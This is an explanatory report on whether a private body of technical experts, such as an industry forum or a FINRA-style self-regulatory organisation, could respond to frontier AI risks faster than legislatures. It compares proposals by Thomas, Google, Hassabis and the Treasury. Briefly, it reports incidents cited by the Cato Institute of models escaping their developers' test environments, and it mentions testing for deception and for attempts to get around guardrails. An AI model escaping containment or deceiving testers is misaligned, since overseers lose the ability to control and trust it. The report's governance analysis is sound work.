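# Whether a private body of technical experts can respond to frontier AI risks faster than legislators

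## What does it mean to respond faster?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code, analyse images and operate software, whereas older AI programs each did one job. A few companies make frontier models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States. New models appear every few months, and legislatures seldom finish a law in that time. In 2026 several of these companies, some US officials and some scholars therefore proposed a private body of technical experts that could write and update safety rules more quickly. Whether it would be faster depends on the kind of private body, the part of government it is compared with, and the point at which a response counts as complete.

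### Frontier AI and its risks

Definitions of the frontier differ because it moves. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months (*Our mission*). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for computing power. A regulator needs a definition that is easier to check. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) would start with any organisation that maintains a model trained with 10^26 or more floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). He concedes that this figure measures the scale of training and is a poor guide to what a model can do. A number in a statute is easier to apply than a capability test, which requires a new judgement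 for each model, but it is soon out of date.

Three dangers recur in the debate: cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals can use the same skill to break into a hospital's network. The worry about biological weapons is that a model could coach a novice through expert laboratory work. Several developers could not rule this out in their tests, so they added safeguards to models they released in 2025.

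Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that systems were not yet capable of this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has since pointed to incidents in which models running inside AI companies escaped their developers' test environments.

### Four kinds of private body

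"Private body" covers institutions with very different powers. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* places them on a scale from voluntary codes and standards bodies to organisations that enforce rulebooks, audit companies and impose sanctions.

A **voluntary industry forum** is a group that companies choose to join and pay fees to. Its recommendations are not binding, so a member that disregards them may embarrass itself but does not break the law. The Frontier Model Forum, which dates from 2023, works this way, and its operating board is made up of representatives from member firms. According to the forum's *Membership*, applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and must have a record of commitment to safety.

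In a **technical standards committee**, specialists from companies, universities and public agencies agree on a written method, such as how to test a model's safeguards. Their employers usually pay for their time, and the host organisation relies on income from membership dues and document sales. The standard is voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they approach incorporating national and international standards, but leaves the choice of standard to the company.

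A **self-regulatory organisation (SRO)** is a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry, which usually funds it. In a **supervised SRO**, a government agency, the supervisor, can approve, change or overturn its rules and decisions. The standard example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas lists the main features as mandatory membership, industry funding and a supervisor with the power to direct or veto. The rules have the force of law for members. A firm can appeal a decision to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

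The last kind is a market of **competing private auditors licensed by government**. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposed that government set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, which compete on cost and efficiency. Each AI company buys oversight from one of them and is bound by its requirements. A regulator that fails to deliver the outcomes can lose its licence. The quality of the regulators' work depends on the government's checks, so a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), asks governments to build enough expertise to judge the results and make the threat of losing a licence realistic.

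US lawmakers have so far taken up a more limited version, in which auditors check companies but do not govern them. As of July 2026, Illinois had the only US AI law that requires third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A federal discussion draft would have the government license "independent verification organizations" for large developers to hire. California has created a framework for such organisations, but the trade publication CIO Dive describes the audits companies seek there as voluntary.

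### Three public actors

Legislatures, regulatory agencies and executives with emergency or national security powers work at very different speeds, and people who complain that government is slow do not distinguish between them.

A legislature can impose duties on everyone in its territory and create new agencies, but it has to assemble a majority for each law. California's SB 813, the bill behind the state's verification organisations, took more than 18 months to become law. Its sponsor introduced it on 21 February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *SB 813*, and it became law on 9 September 2026. The state agency in charge then has until 1 January 2028 to take the first required steps on selecting and regulating the organisations. The bill also changed considerably before it passed, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. An early text gave developers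 of certified models a presumption of reasonable care if someone sued them over an injury. The final text has no such presumption, and its main provisions include working groups and a report to the legislature.

Regulatory agencies act under powers that a legislature has already granted, so they can write and amend detailed rules without a new vote. In the United States they normally have to publish a proposal and take public comments first, and civil service pay makes it hard for them to hire AI engineers. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory exempt an agency from both constraints and fund it from industry fees, but he argues that in practice Congress repeatedly does this for self-regulatory organizations (SROs) but never for a direct regulator.

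The executive branch can act within hours. At 5:21pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for every customer the same day. The directive was the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc,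 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

A private body would struggle to respond faster than that. The claim that outside experts are faster than government applies to legislatures and, with less certainty, to agencies.

### Five stages of response time

Response time is the time from the first credible sign of a risk to a change in what companies do about it. It has five stages, and a body that is quick at one may be slow at another.

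1. **Noticing the risk.** Someone has to find the problem and tell those who can act. Companies see most of the evidence first and have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities and threats, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*.
2. **Agreeing a rule.** Experts or politicians settle what companies should do.
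3. **Making it binding.** A recommendation becomes an obligation. In a supervised SRO this takes the supervisor's approval.
4. **Getting companies to comply.** Engineers change the product, and someone checks that they did.
5. **Revising the rule.** Models change and attackers adapt, so the rule needs replacing. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes this as the pacing problem: a framework for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

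To see how the stages interact, suppose a researcher at an AI company finds that a user can plan an attack on a water-treatment plant by splitting the work into twenty harmless-looking requests and spreading them over several accounts. The company's filters check each account separately, so they miss the pattern. Six companies offer models good enough for this method to work, and five of them belong to a forum. The remedy is to monitor across accounts, which costs money and slows the service.

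In the forum, the other four members hear the news within a week, and their engineers soon agree on a recommended practice. Four members adopt it. The fifth puts it off because of a product launch, and the sixth company has made no commitments.

A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) with all six companies as members starts more slowly, because companies are more reluctant to report problems to a body that can punish them. Its staff draft a rule, its board votes on it, and the supervisor takes public comments before approving it. Examiners then visit all six companies.

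The legislature learns of the matter months later, after press reports. The table uses the actual intervals of SB 813 for the time the legislature needs to agree on a law and bring it into operation. All other durations are invented to show the structure of the problem and are not estimates.

| Stage | Forum | Supervised SRO | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 week | 3 weeks | 16 weeks |
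| Agreeing a rule | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 81 weeks |
| Making it binding | never | 12 weeks | 68 weeks |
| Getting companies to comply | 5 weeks, four companies | 8 weeks, all six | 12 weeks, all six |
| Time until all six have changed | never | 33 weeks | 177 weeks |
| Revising the rule | 3 weeks | 22 weeks | 149 weeks |

The forum is quickest to notice, to agree and to revise, and after twelve weeks most of the industry has fixed the problem. It still loses the comparison because two models remain unprotected and an attacker needs only one. If the sixth company did not exist and the fifth had cooperated, the forum would have finished 21 weeks before the SRO. How fast a forum responds therefore depends a good deal on whether the companies that most need to change join and cooperate.

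The SRO's 33 weeks also depend on it already existing. Thomas regards legislation as essential for an SRO with mandatory membership and binding rules. If the water-plant trick came to light before Congress had passed that statute, the SRO would first have to wait for the legislature. At SB 813's pace, that would add 81 weeks, for a total of 114, before counting the time to hire staff and elect a board. Work done in advance can also make the public side faster. A legislature that had already given an agency standing power to order new safeguards would not need another bill for each new trick.

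### Fast rules that fail

A body could finish all five stages quickly and leave the public no safer, because the rule was wrong, weak or ignored.

Responding faster makes the wrong rule more likely. AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." The June order against Anthropic may have rested on too little evidence. According to the company, the government's letter gave no specifics, and the technique that apparently caused the alarm exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is right without the government's evidence. Experts can make this kind of error too. The Council on Foreign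 Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, so a technical body could quickly require a test that measures the wrong thing.

The typical danger of letting an industry write its own rules is that they will be weak. A regulator is captured when its decisions bend towards the interests of those it regulates. Capture can make a private body faster, because members easily agree on rules that place few burdens on them. Thomas, who favours a self-regulatory organisation, thinks that without outside pressure its best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. He proposes a government backstop, in which a public supervisor could request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the organisation's response fell short.

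Companies can also ignore a rule that carries no penalty. SB 813, as amended on 16 June 2026, called for a review of the state's AI standards at least once a year, which is fast for a public body. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that the bill created no liability solely for failing to meet a standard. Penalties would change that, but they would also cause delay. The Cato Institute argues that the more power a private body has to fine companies or block their models, the more government supervision and appeal procedure it needs, and the more it resembles the agencies it was supposed to outpace. Cato would have private experts update technical standards continuously and reserve the slower procedures for decisions such as stopping a model's release.

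## Why might a private body of experts be faster?

The argument for a private body has four premises. AI changes faster than legislatures can write statutes. The people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. A private body can match those companies' salaries, which a government agency cannot. And it can write a rule without assembling a legislative majority or completing all the procedure that slows an agency. All four premises contain some truth, but much of the speed comes from taking technical detail out of statutes, and a legislature can also delegate that detail to a public agency.

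### Technology outruns statutes

The pacing problem, in which law lags behind technology, is older than frontier AI. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) found that legislation is often gridlocked, regulation is frequently ossified, and courts are slow. As a result, some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others, as nanotechnology long did, under none. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalled that some people had insisted fifteen years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

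The mismatch is larger for frontier AI because, as Bengio and colleagues note, capabilities improve significantly from month to month. They give the example of a threshold based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, as a rule that could become outdated. Developers can now also improve a model's abilities by letting it calculate for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

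Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, disputes that law should try to keep up with technology. He argues that general law already covers most of what new technology does, because courts can compensate people for harm, enforce contracts and punish fraud whatever tool the wrongdoer used. He traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT, and thinks the resulting laws tend to protect established companies and become brittle. He would mostly leave judges to adapt the law case by case.

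Liability works better for defamation by chatbot than for a biological attack, because a court awards damages after the injury, and a company that has caused a catastrophe will not have the money to pay them. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, concludes that companies will discount such liability in advance, so somebody has to impose checks before release. Those checks have to be specific, which means they go out of date and need updating. This does not favour private bodies in particular, because a compute threshold in a private rulebook goes out of date on the same day as the identical threshold in a statute.

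### Companies hold the knowledge

A regulator of frontier AI needs to know what data a model learned from, how the developer trained it and how it performed in safety tests. Thomas notes that much of this is either proprietary or tacit, meaning staff know it but have never written it down. An outsider has to ask for it, wait, and then work out what it means. Thomas proposes that companies lend researchers to the technical committees that write the rules.

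Being private does not by itself give a body of independent experts inside knowledge of AI companies' models. Its staff, like a government agency's, start outside the companies, and a company may hesitate to explain a weakness in its model to a committee that includes its rivals. An agency with legal power to demand documents could obtain some information that a voluntary body could not, and it could also invite company engineers onto its committees.

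Experts with inside knowledge still have to do some guesswork. Dickinson argues that rule-makers in a fast-moving field must predict how the technology will develop, so they write rules before it is clear what problems the rules need to solve. He is criticizing legislatures and agencies, but engineers who know today's models well can also be wrong about next year's.

### Private bodies can pay market salaries

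In his July proposal, Thomas says a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Joseph Hoefer, of the firm Monument Advocacy, similarly argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that AI companies recruit on market terms, and that a private body could use members' fees to pay for evaluators and testing equipment without waiting for Congress to appropriate money.

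The new body's members could afford to hire technical staff. Two hundred engineers, at Thomas's rate of $1 million each, would cost $200 million a year, compared with FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion. Thomas guesses that the body would have a dozen members, so each would pay about $17 million a year. The computing for a single frontier model already costs billions of dollars.

This is probably the strongest of the four premises, but it applies to only part of the response time. Well-paid engineers can notice a problem and draft a rule quickly. If a supervisor then has to approve the rule, and its staff earn civil service salaries, the approval stage faces the same shortage of experts. The supervisor can approve the draft without understanding it, or take a long time to review it.

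### Less bargaining and less procedure

Each technical detail in a bill gives some legislator or lobbyist a reason to hold out. Under Thomas's plan, Congress would settle only the structure of the SRO and leave the details to people who understand them. Some of the bargaining would move inside the SRO, because every rule burdens some developers more than others. A company whose models are poor at biology would accept a strict biology test but might fight a strict hacking test. Still, a dozen companies can probably reach agreement sooner than Congress.

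The claim about procedure is harder to judge. Many legal scholars believe that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements to the public comment process, known as "notice and comment", that rule-writing has "ossified". Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested this on every rule that the Interior Department put through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years up to 1975 with the supposedly ossified years after, and found mixed and rather weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem. Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and suggested that procedural constraints may even speed rules up.

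In GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the law professor Richard Pierce disagreed, replying that the people who know the agencies best overwhelmingly regard slow rule-writing as a serious problem. The disagreement is partly about which rules to look at. In the rulemakings described in Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, the median time from first notice to final rule was 401 days, and 46.3% took less than a year. But the Environmental Protection Agency's air office typically needed two and a half years for a significant rule. Rules that began with an advance notice, an early call for views before the formal proposal, took more than four years on average, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016).

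Agencies may use advance notices mainly for complicated or contentious rules, which might be slow whatever the procedure. In *Ossification's Demise*, Johnson found that the Environmental Protection Agency took only slightly longer over rules subject to the strictest procedures than over others, though he cautioned that it might have been keeping its most contentious rules out of the process. Rules on frontier AI would be both technical and contentious, so they would probably take longer than the median of 401 days.

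Agencies also have more control over their pace than the ossification argument implies. *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures* (Bils, Carroll and Rothenberg, 2020) reports that agencies often claim an action is exempt from notice and comment, and that courts typically agree. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), an analysis of more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus, found that agencies speed up or delay rules depending on whether the political climate suits them. A supervising agency could delay an SRO's rules for the same reason.

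A private body can avoid all of this if its rules are not binding. Marchant calls such measures "soft law": guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court enforces directly. He and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Governments had set up more of the programmes than any other kind of organisation. Public authorities can also act quickly when their rules are not binding.

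### How old is the knowledge in a rule?

A small calculation separates the effect of delegation from the effect of private status. Suppose a rule-maker revises a safety test every T months and each revision takes L months to adopt. If the experts' knowledge is current when they start a revision, it is L months old when the new test takes effect and L + T months old when the next version replaces it. The knowledge in the test is therefore L + T/2 months old on average.

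A researcher who finds a flaw at a random moment also waits T/2 + L months on average, with T/2 months until the next revision begins and L months until it takes effect. All the durations in the table are invented.

| Who sets the test | Months between revisions (T) | Months to adopt (L) | Average age in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private body that adopts its own rules | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Private body that needs a supervisor's approval | 3 | 8 | 9.5 |
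| Legislature, in the statute itself | 24 | 9 | 21 |
| Agency with statutory power to revise tests | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The private body that adopts its own rules is much faster than the legislature, but the agency is equally fast. This is because both have the same timetable and the formula doesn't account for who employs the experts. Approval by a supervisor adds seven months, more than the private body could save by revising its test every week.

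Delegating to an agency does not help much if the agency follows its ordinary procedure. If it revised its tests every year and each revision took the median 401 days (about thirteen months) to adopt, the tests in force would be nineteen months old on average, only slightly newer than under the statute. So the agency needs an exemption from that procedure as well as the power to set tests, and Thomas doubts that Congress would ever grant the exemption.

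### Would Congress free an agency?

Thomas admits that Congress could give an agency the same freedoms over pay, funding and procedure as an SRO, but says that it never has. Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million, and it has preferred to set up SROs for securities, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

Thomas's prediction about Congress is reasonable, but "never" is too strong for each freedom taken separately. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself with fees from those banks and sets its own pay scales. The main statute on administrative procedure exempts whole subjects from notice and comment, including military and foreign affairs. Thomas's claim is more plausible for the full combination of freedoms, and for salaries of $1 million.

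His own proposal also needs an act of Congress before the SRO's rules can bind anyone. The choice is therefore between two statutes that do not yet exist. The SRO's statute is more likely to pass if AI companies would lobby for it and against a new agency, but that political advantage would not make the SRO any faster than the agency once both were running.

Thomas's SRO would not have complete freedom either. In April he wanted minor changes, including updates to test benchmarks, to take effect immediately, with a period in which the supervisor could suspend them. In July he wrote that the supervisor must approve all new rules, for constitutional reasons. The two positions may be compatible if a benchmark update does not count as a new rule. But a small change in a passing score can decide whether a company may release a model, so a company that fails would dispute that the change is minor.

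### Who should complete the law?

Grajzl and Murrell (2007) model the choice between public and private rule-making in *Allocating lawmaking powers*. A legislature can pass only an outline, and unforeseen events later change the law's effects, so somebody has to write supplementary rules to correct them. The government has that power under government regulation, and the industry has it under self-regulation. In both cases the two sides bargain over the result, while consumers influence it only through the government. Grajzl and Murrell assume that corrections cost less under self-regulation because companies know more and work less formally.

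Self-regulation then leaves society better off when

σ²/(p − c)² + ¾α² − ½α > 0.

Here σ² measures how unpredictable the law's effects are. Producers prefer rule p and consumers prefer rule c, so (p − c)² measures how far apart their preferences are. The government gives consumers a weight of α, which runs from 0 to 1.

Greater uncertainty (σ²) favours self-regulation, because being able to correct rules easily is then worth more. If α is above two-thirds, self-regulation is always better, since the industry's influence offsets a government that leans too far towards consumers. Government regulation is most likely to be better when α is one-third, but even then only if σ² is less than a twelfth of (p − c)², the squared gap between the two sides' preferred rules. If that gap is 6 units, for example, σ² has to be below 3. In that range the government's slowness helps by making it harder for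 the industry to bargain the rules away from what the legislature passed.

Frontier AI is highly uncertain, which counts in favour of self-regulation. But companies and the public may want very different rules about catastrophic risk, which counts against self-regulation when the government favours the industry. Grajzl and Murrell's model assumes that private bodies are more flexible, so it cannot show that they are. They note that a government regulator with the same flexibility would produce the same social welfare, as the table also suggests.

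In the model, the threat of government action affects bargaining because each side considers what will happen if talks fail. Whichever side doesn't write the rules has to offer the other something to change them, so delegating to the industry weakens the government in every later negotiation unless it keeps some power to act alone. A government close to the industry will sometimes delegate even though regulating directly would be better for society.

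### How strictly would members police each other?

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models enforcement by a self-regulatory organization (SRO). A client hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment. Only the agent sees the return, so he can report a lower one and keep the difference. The SRO decides how often to investigate and how heavily to punish, and it acts in the interest of its members, the agents.

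Such an SRO investigates less often than clients would like, partly because rare investigations raise every member's income. When investigations are rare, clients have to pay agents generous success fees to keep them honest. An earlier version of the paper, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), found that cheaper investigations might even lead the SRO to investigate less. So better tools for testing AI models would not necessarily lead to more testing.

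After a self-regulatory organization (SRO) acts, the government can add its own investigations, though at a higher cost. This threat leads the SRO to enforce just strictly enough to keep the government from stepping in.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) describes a laboratory game in which participants played a self-regulatory organization (SRO) and the government. In the baseline version, the SRO can investigate none, 32% or 67% of the reported poor returns. Without a government, it earns 17 points at 32% and 11 at 67%, so it chooses the laxer policy. When the government can step in, it responds to the 32% policy with extra investigations, which reduce the SRO's score to 10. The stricter policy then becomes the better choice, because it still earns 11 and gives the government no reason to act. The participants behaved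 largely as the theory predicts. With some other payoffs, however, the SRO does better by staying lax and leaving the remaining investigations to the government.

The government in this model never has to investigate, but it must be able to. That is a problem for the case for a private AI regulator, which assumes that government lacks the experts. If the government cannot test a frontier model itself, even slowly and at great expense, companies have little reason to fear that it will step in, and the self-regulatory organization (SRO) can be as lax as its members like.

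FINRA's record gives the theory some support. *The self-regulation of investment bankers*, a study of every FINRA disciplinary matter from January 2008 to June 2013, found that FINRA sanctioned remarkably few investment bankers and argued that so few sanctions deter too little misconduct. The low count could also mean there was little misconduct to punish.

### Self-regulation to keep a law away

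Both models so far assume a regulator exists. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that companies restrain themselves before any law requires it because doing so can prevent political campaigns. Campaigning is expensive for the public, so a campaign may not be worth the trouble if companies already offer part of what it would achieve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign to pass it would cost 60, leaving a net gain of 40. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 41, the law would add only 59, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public gains 41 instead of 40, and the companies avoid the stricter rules. If the campaign cost only 10, the companies would have to offer measures worth more than 90, and if it cost more than 100, they would not need to offer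 anything.

The quality of self-regulation thus depends on how easily the public could get a law passed if companies did not regulate themselves. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies released less where membership of conservation groups grew, which the researchers took as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. By the same logic, AI companies have most reason to build a serious private body while a strict statute looks likely, and could let it weaken once that threat has passed.

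Voluntary action can also directly reduce demand for a law. The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* presented voters, activists and government officials with voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so full membership is a realistic goal. A private body that signed them all up quickly might weaken demand for the statute that would make its rules binding.

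## How would the bodies proposed for frontier AI work?

Four designs for a FINRA-style regulator of frontier AI came out between April and July 2026. Thomas, Google and the head of Google's AI laboratory each proposed one, and the fourth was developed inside the Trump administration. They differ over who writes the rules, who approves them, who tests the models and who can punish a company. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had turned to a fifth body, which would have no government supervisor.

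### A new model under Hassabis's plan

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body, funded mostly by industry and under federal oversight, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis is chief executive of Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year, under a board with a majority of independent members (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

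A company that wants to sell a newly trained model in the United States would first have to find out whether the plan covers it. The standards body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score, and set thresholds on them. Only models that clear the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and be covered, wherever they come from and whether or not their developers let anyone download them.

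Hassabis's benchmark threshold would catch a small but very capable model that a training-compute threshold would miss. But he doesn't say who would run the benchmarks to determine whether the plan applies to a model. A company that runs them itself may not try very hard to get a high score. Hassabis told Axios that labs would value the prestige of being at the frontier. That is plausible while the review of frontier models is voluntary, but less so once it becomes compulsory.

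Next, the company shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release, so a company that submits its model three days before launch has still taken part. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that outside testers now get access at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A voluntary review would leave that discretion in place.

The body would then test the model for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, with help from federal agencies and the government's national laboratories where national security is at stake. Other tests would look for attempts to get around safety guardrails and signs of deception. The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

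Hassabis proposes no penalty for a model that does badly in this first phase, so the company could fix it, delay it or release it anyway. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. He expects this requirement to follow quickly, but he doesn't say who would judge whether the tests are robust or what legal power would keep a failed model off the market.

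He suggests revising the tests, perhaps quarterly at first, and replacing benchmarks that have become too easy. With quarterly revisions, the next one would come an average of a month and a half after a researcher discovers a new way to misuse a model. If a company launches a model every four months, its next submission would come an average of two months after the revision. The discovery would therefore affect the company's new releases after about three and a half months, plus the time the body needs to write the test. For models already on sale, labs would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities. That could be much quicker, though the plan sets no deadline.

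Finally, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier labs. Hassabis does not say who would decide on one, what evidence they would need, or how each lab could check that its rivals had slowed down. An agreement among competitors to slow down also raises antitrust questions.

The review would also apply only to models planned for release. A company could use a powerful model in-house without submitting it, even though models running inside AI companies caused some of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026.

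### Google's audits of promises

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* came out on 25 June 2026, nineteen days before Hassabis's essay. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee the organization.

A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google considers training compute a poor measure of risk but would accept 10^26 operations as a placeholder threshold. The FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, would then write a capability test to determine whether a model can meaningfully assist a cyberattack or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

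Under this plan, the imaginary company would first publish its own safety framework, with risk thresholds, countermeasures, security practices and a plan for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. An independent audit firm would check once a year whether it had.

Google calls these audits "procedural". The auditor compares the company's conduct with its own promises, so a company that promised little could pass easily. Auditors would work from a standard set of documents, the company could correct problems before the report became final, and the FARO would receive the report in confidence. If the company launches a model every four months, the next audit comes an average of six months after each launch, when that model's successor is already on sale.

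Audits would become tougher once the FARO had adopted technical standards, with auditors examining the models themselves. Until then, the government would do most of the outside testing. Google wants labs to give the government early access to models that advance sensitive national security capabilities, as the June executive order on AI provides. So the FARO would at first do less than Hassabis's body to find dangers before a model is released.

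It is also unclear how far the FARO could compel anyone. The bodies Google cites as examples, including FINRA, write and enforce binding rules, and Google wants the FARO to enforce safety measures. But Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Frazier and Walker (2026) discussed whether a FARO would stay fast. Frazier, the host, pointed out that the SEC has increased its control over FINRA over time, so a FARO might also become a slow bureaucracy. Walker agreed that its designers should learn from existing bodies but named no particular safeguard.

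### The Treasury secretary's plan

Less is known about the government's own plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator reporting to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg could not establish what tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

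The plan would give both Wall Street firms and AI developers a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks are likely targets of AI-assisted hacking, so they have a reason to demand strict cybersecurity tests that developers might resist, but much less reason to press for strict tests of biological risk.

The SEC has unmatched experience supervising private regulators, but Thomas objects that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

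### Thomas's supervisor with a deadline

Thomas gives the most detail about what happens when the parties disagree. The supervisor would control the membership threshold of 10^26 training operations, because existing members could otherwise change it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has twelve public governors and ten from industry. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both groups, which should produce governors both sides respect but also lets either group keep a seat empty. The supervisor could veto the chosen candidate. Hassabis wants to appoint winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but Thomas thinks governors need judgement and political skill, since the staff would draft the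 rules and run the tests.

In the invented water-plant case, Thomas's supervisor could ask the SRO for a rule on monitoring across accounts, and a statute would set the deadline. The technical staff would draft a rule, the board would vote on it, and the supervisor would approve it or send it back. If the SRO missed the deadline, or proposed to monitor only a small share of accounts, the supervisor could impose its own rule.

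Thomas models this power on two existing ones. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the private body that oversees the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular matter but cannot punish an inadequate response. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises. An AI supervisor would have both powers, within limits that prevent it from taking over the drafting altogether.

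The threat only works if the supervisor can write a competent rule. Thomas would therefore build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already evaluates frontier models before release. He would also have one group of SRO staff write the tests and a different group audit companies throughout a model's life, including models that a company uses only internally. The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, while the supervisor concentrated on large fines and suspensions.

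| Design | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Who tests models | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The body, at first with the labs' advice | Unclear, though a federal agency oversees the body | The body, with federal agencies | Nobody at first; later a failed model cannot enter the US market |
| Google | The FARO, drawing on industry and international standards | A federal agency with a veto | Companies at first, independent auditors later | The FARO, by means still unclear |
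| Bessent | AI developers and Wall Street firms would both have a say | Possibly the SEC | Unclear | Unclear |
| Thomas | The SRO's staff and board | The supervisor, which can also write its own | The SRO's enforcement staff | The SRO, with the supervisor handling major violations |

Unlike FINRA, whoever tests the models will have to handle findings that are themselves dangerous, such as a report showing exactly how a model can break into a power grid. The Council on Foreign Relations expects a body with early access to every lab's models to become a prime target for spies. The Council recommends deciding before the first test which findings to publish, which to share only with the lab and which to classify. Otherwise officials might classify too much, and a warning that other developers need could reach them late or not at all.

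### How the government dropped out

The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. The order stalled after Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. It is not clear how closely the draft order followed Bessent's plan.

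The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November midterm elections, so no statute was about to replace the order.

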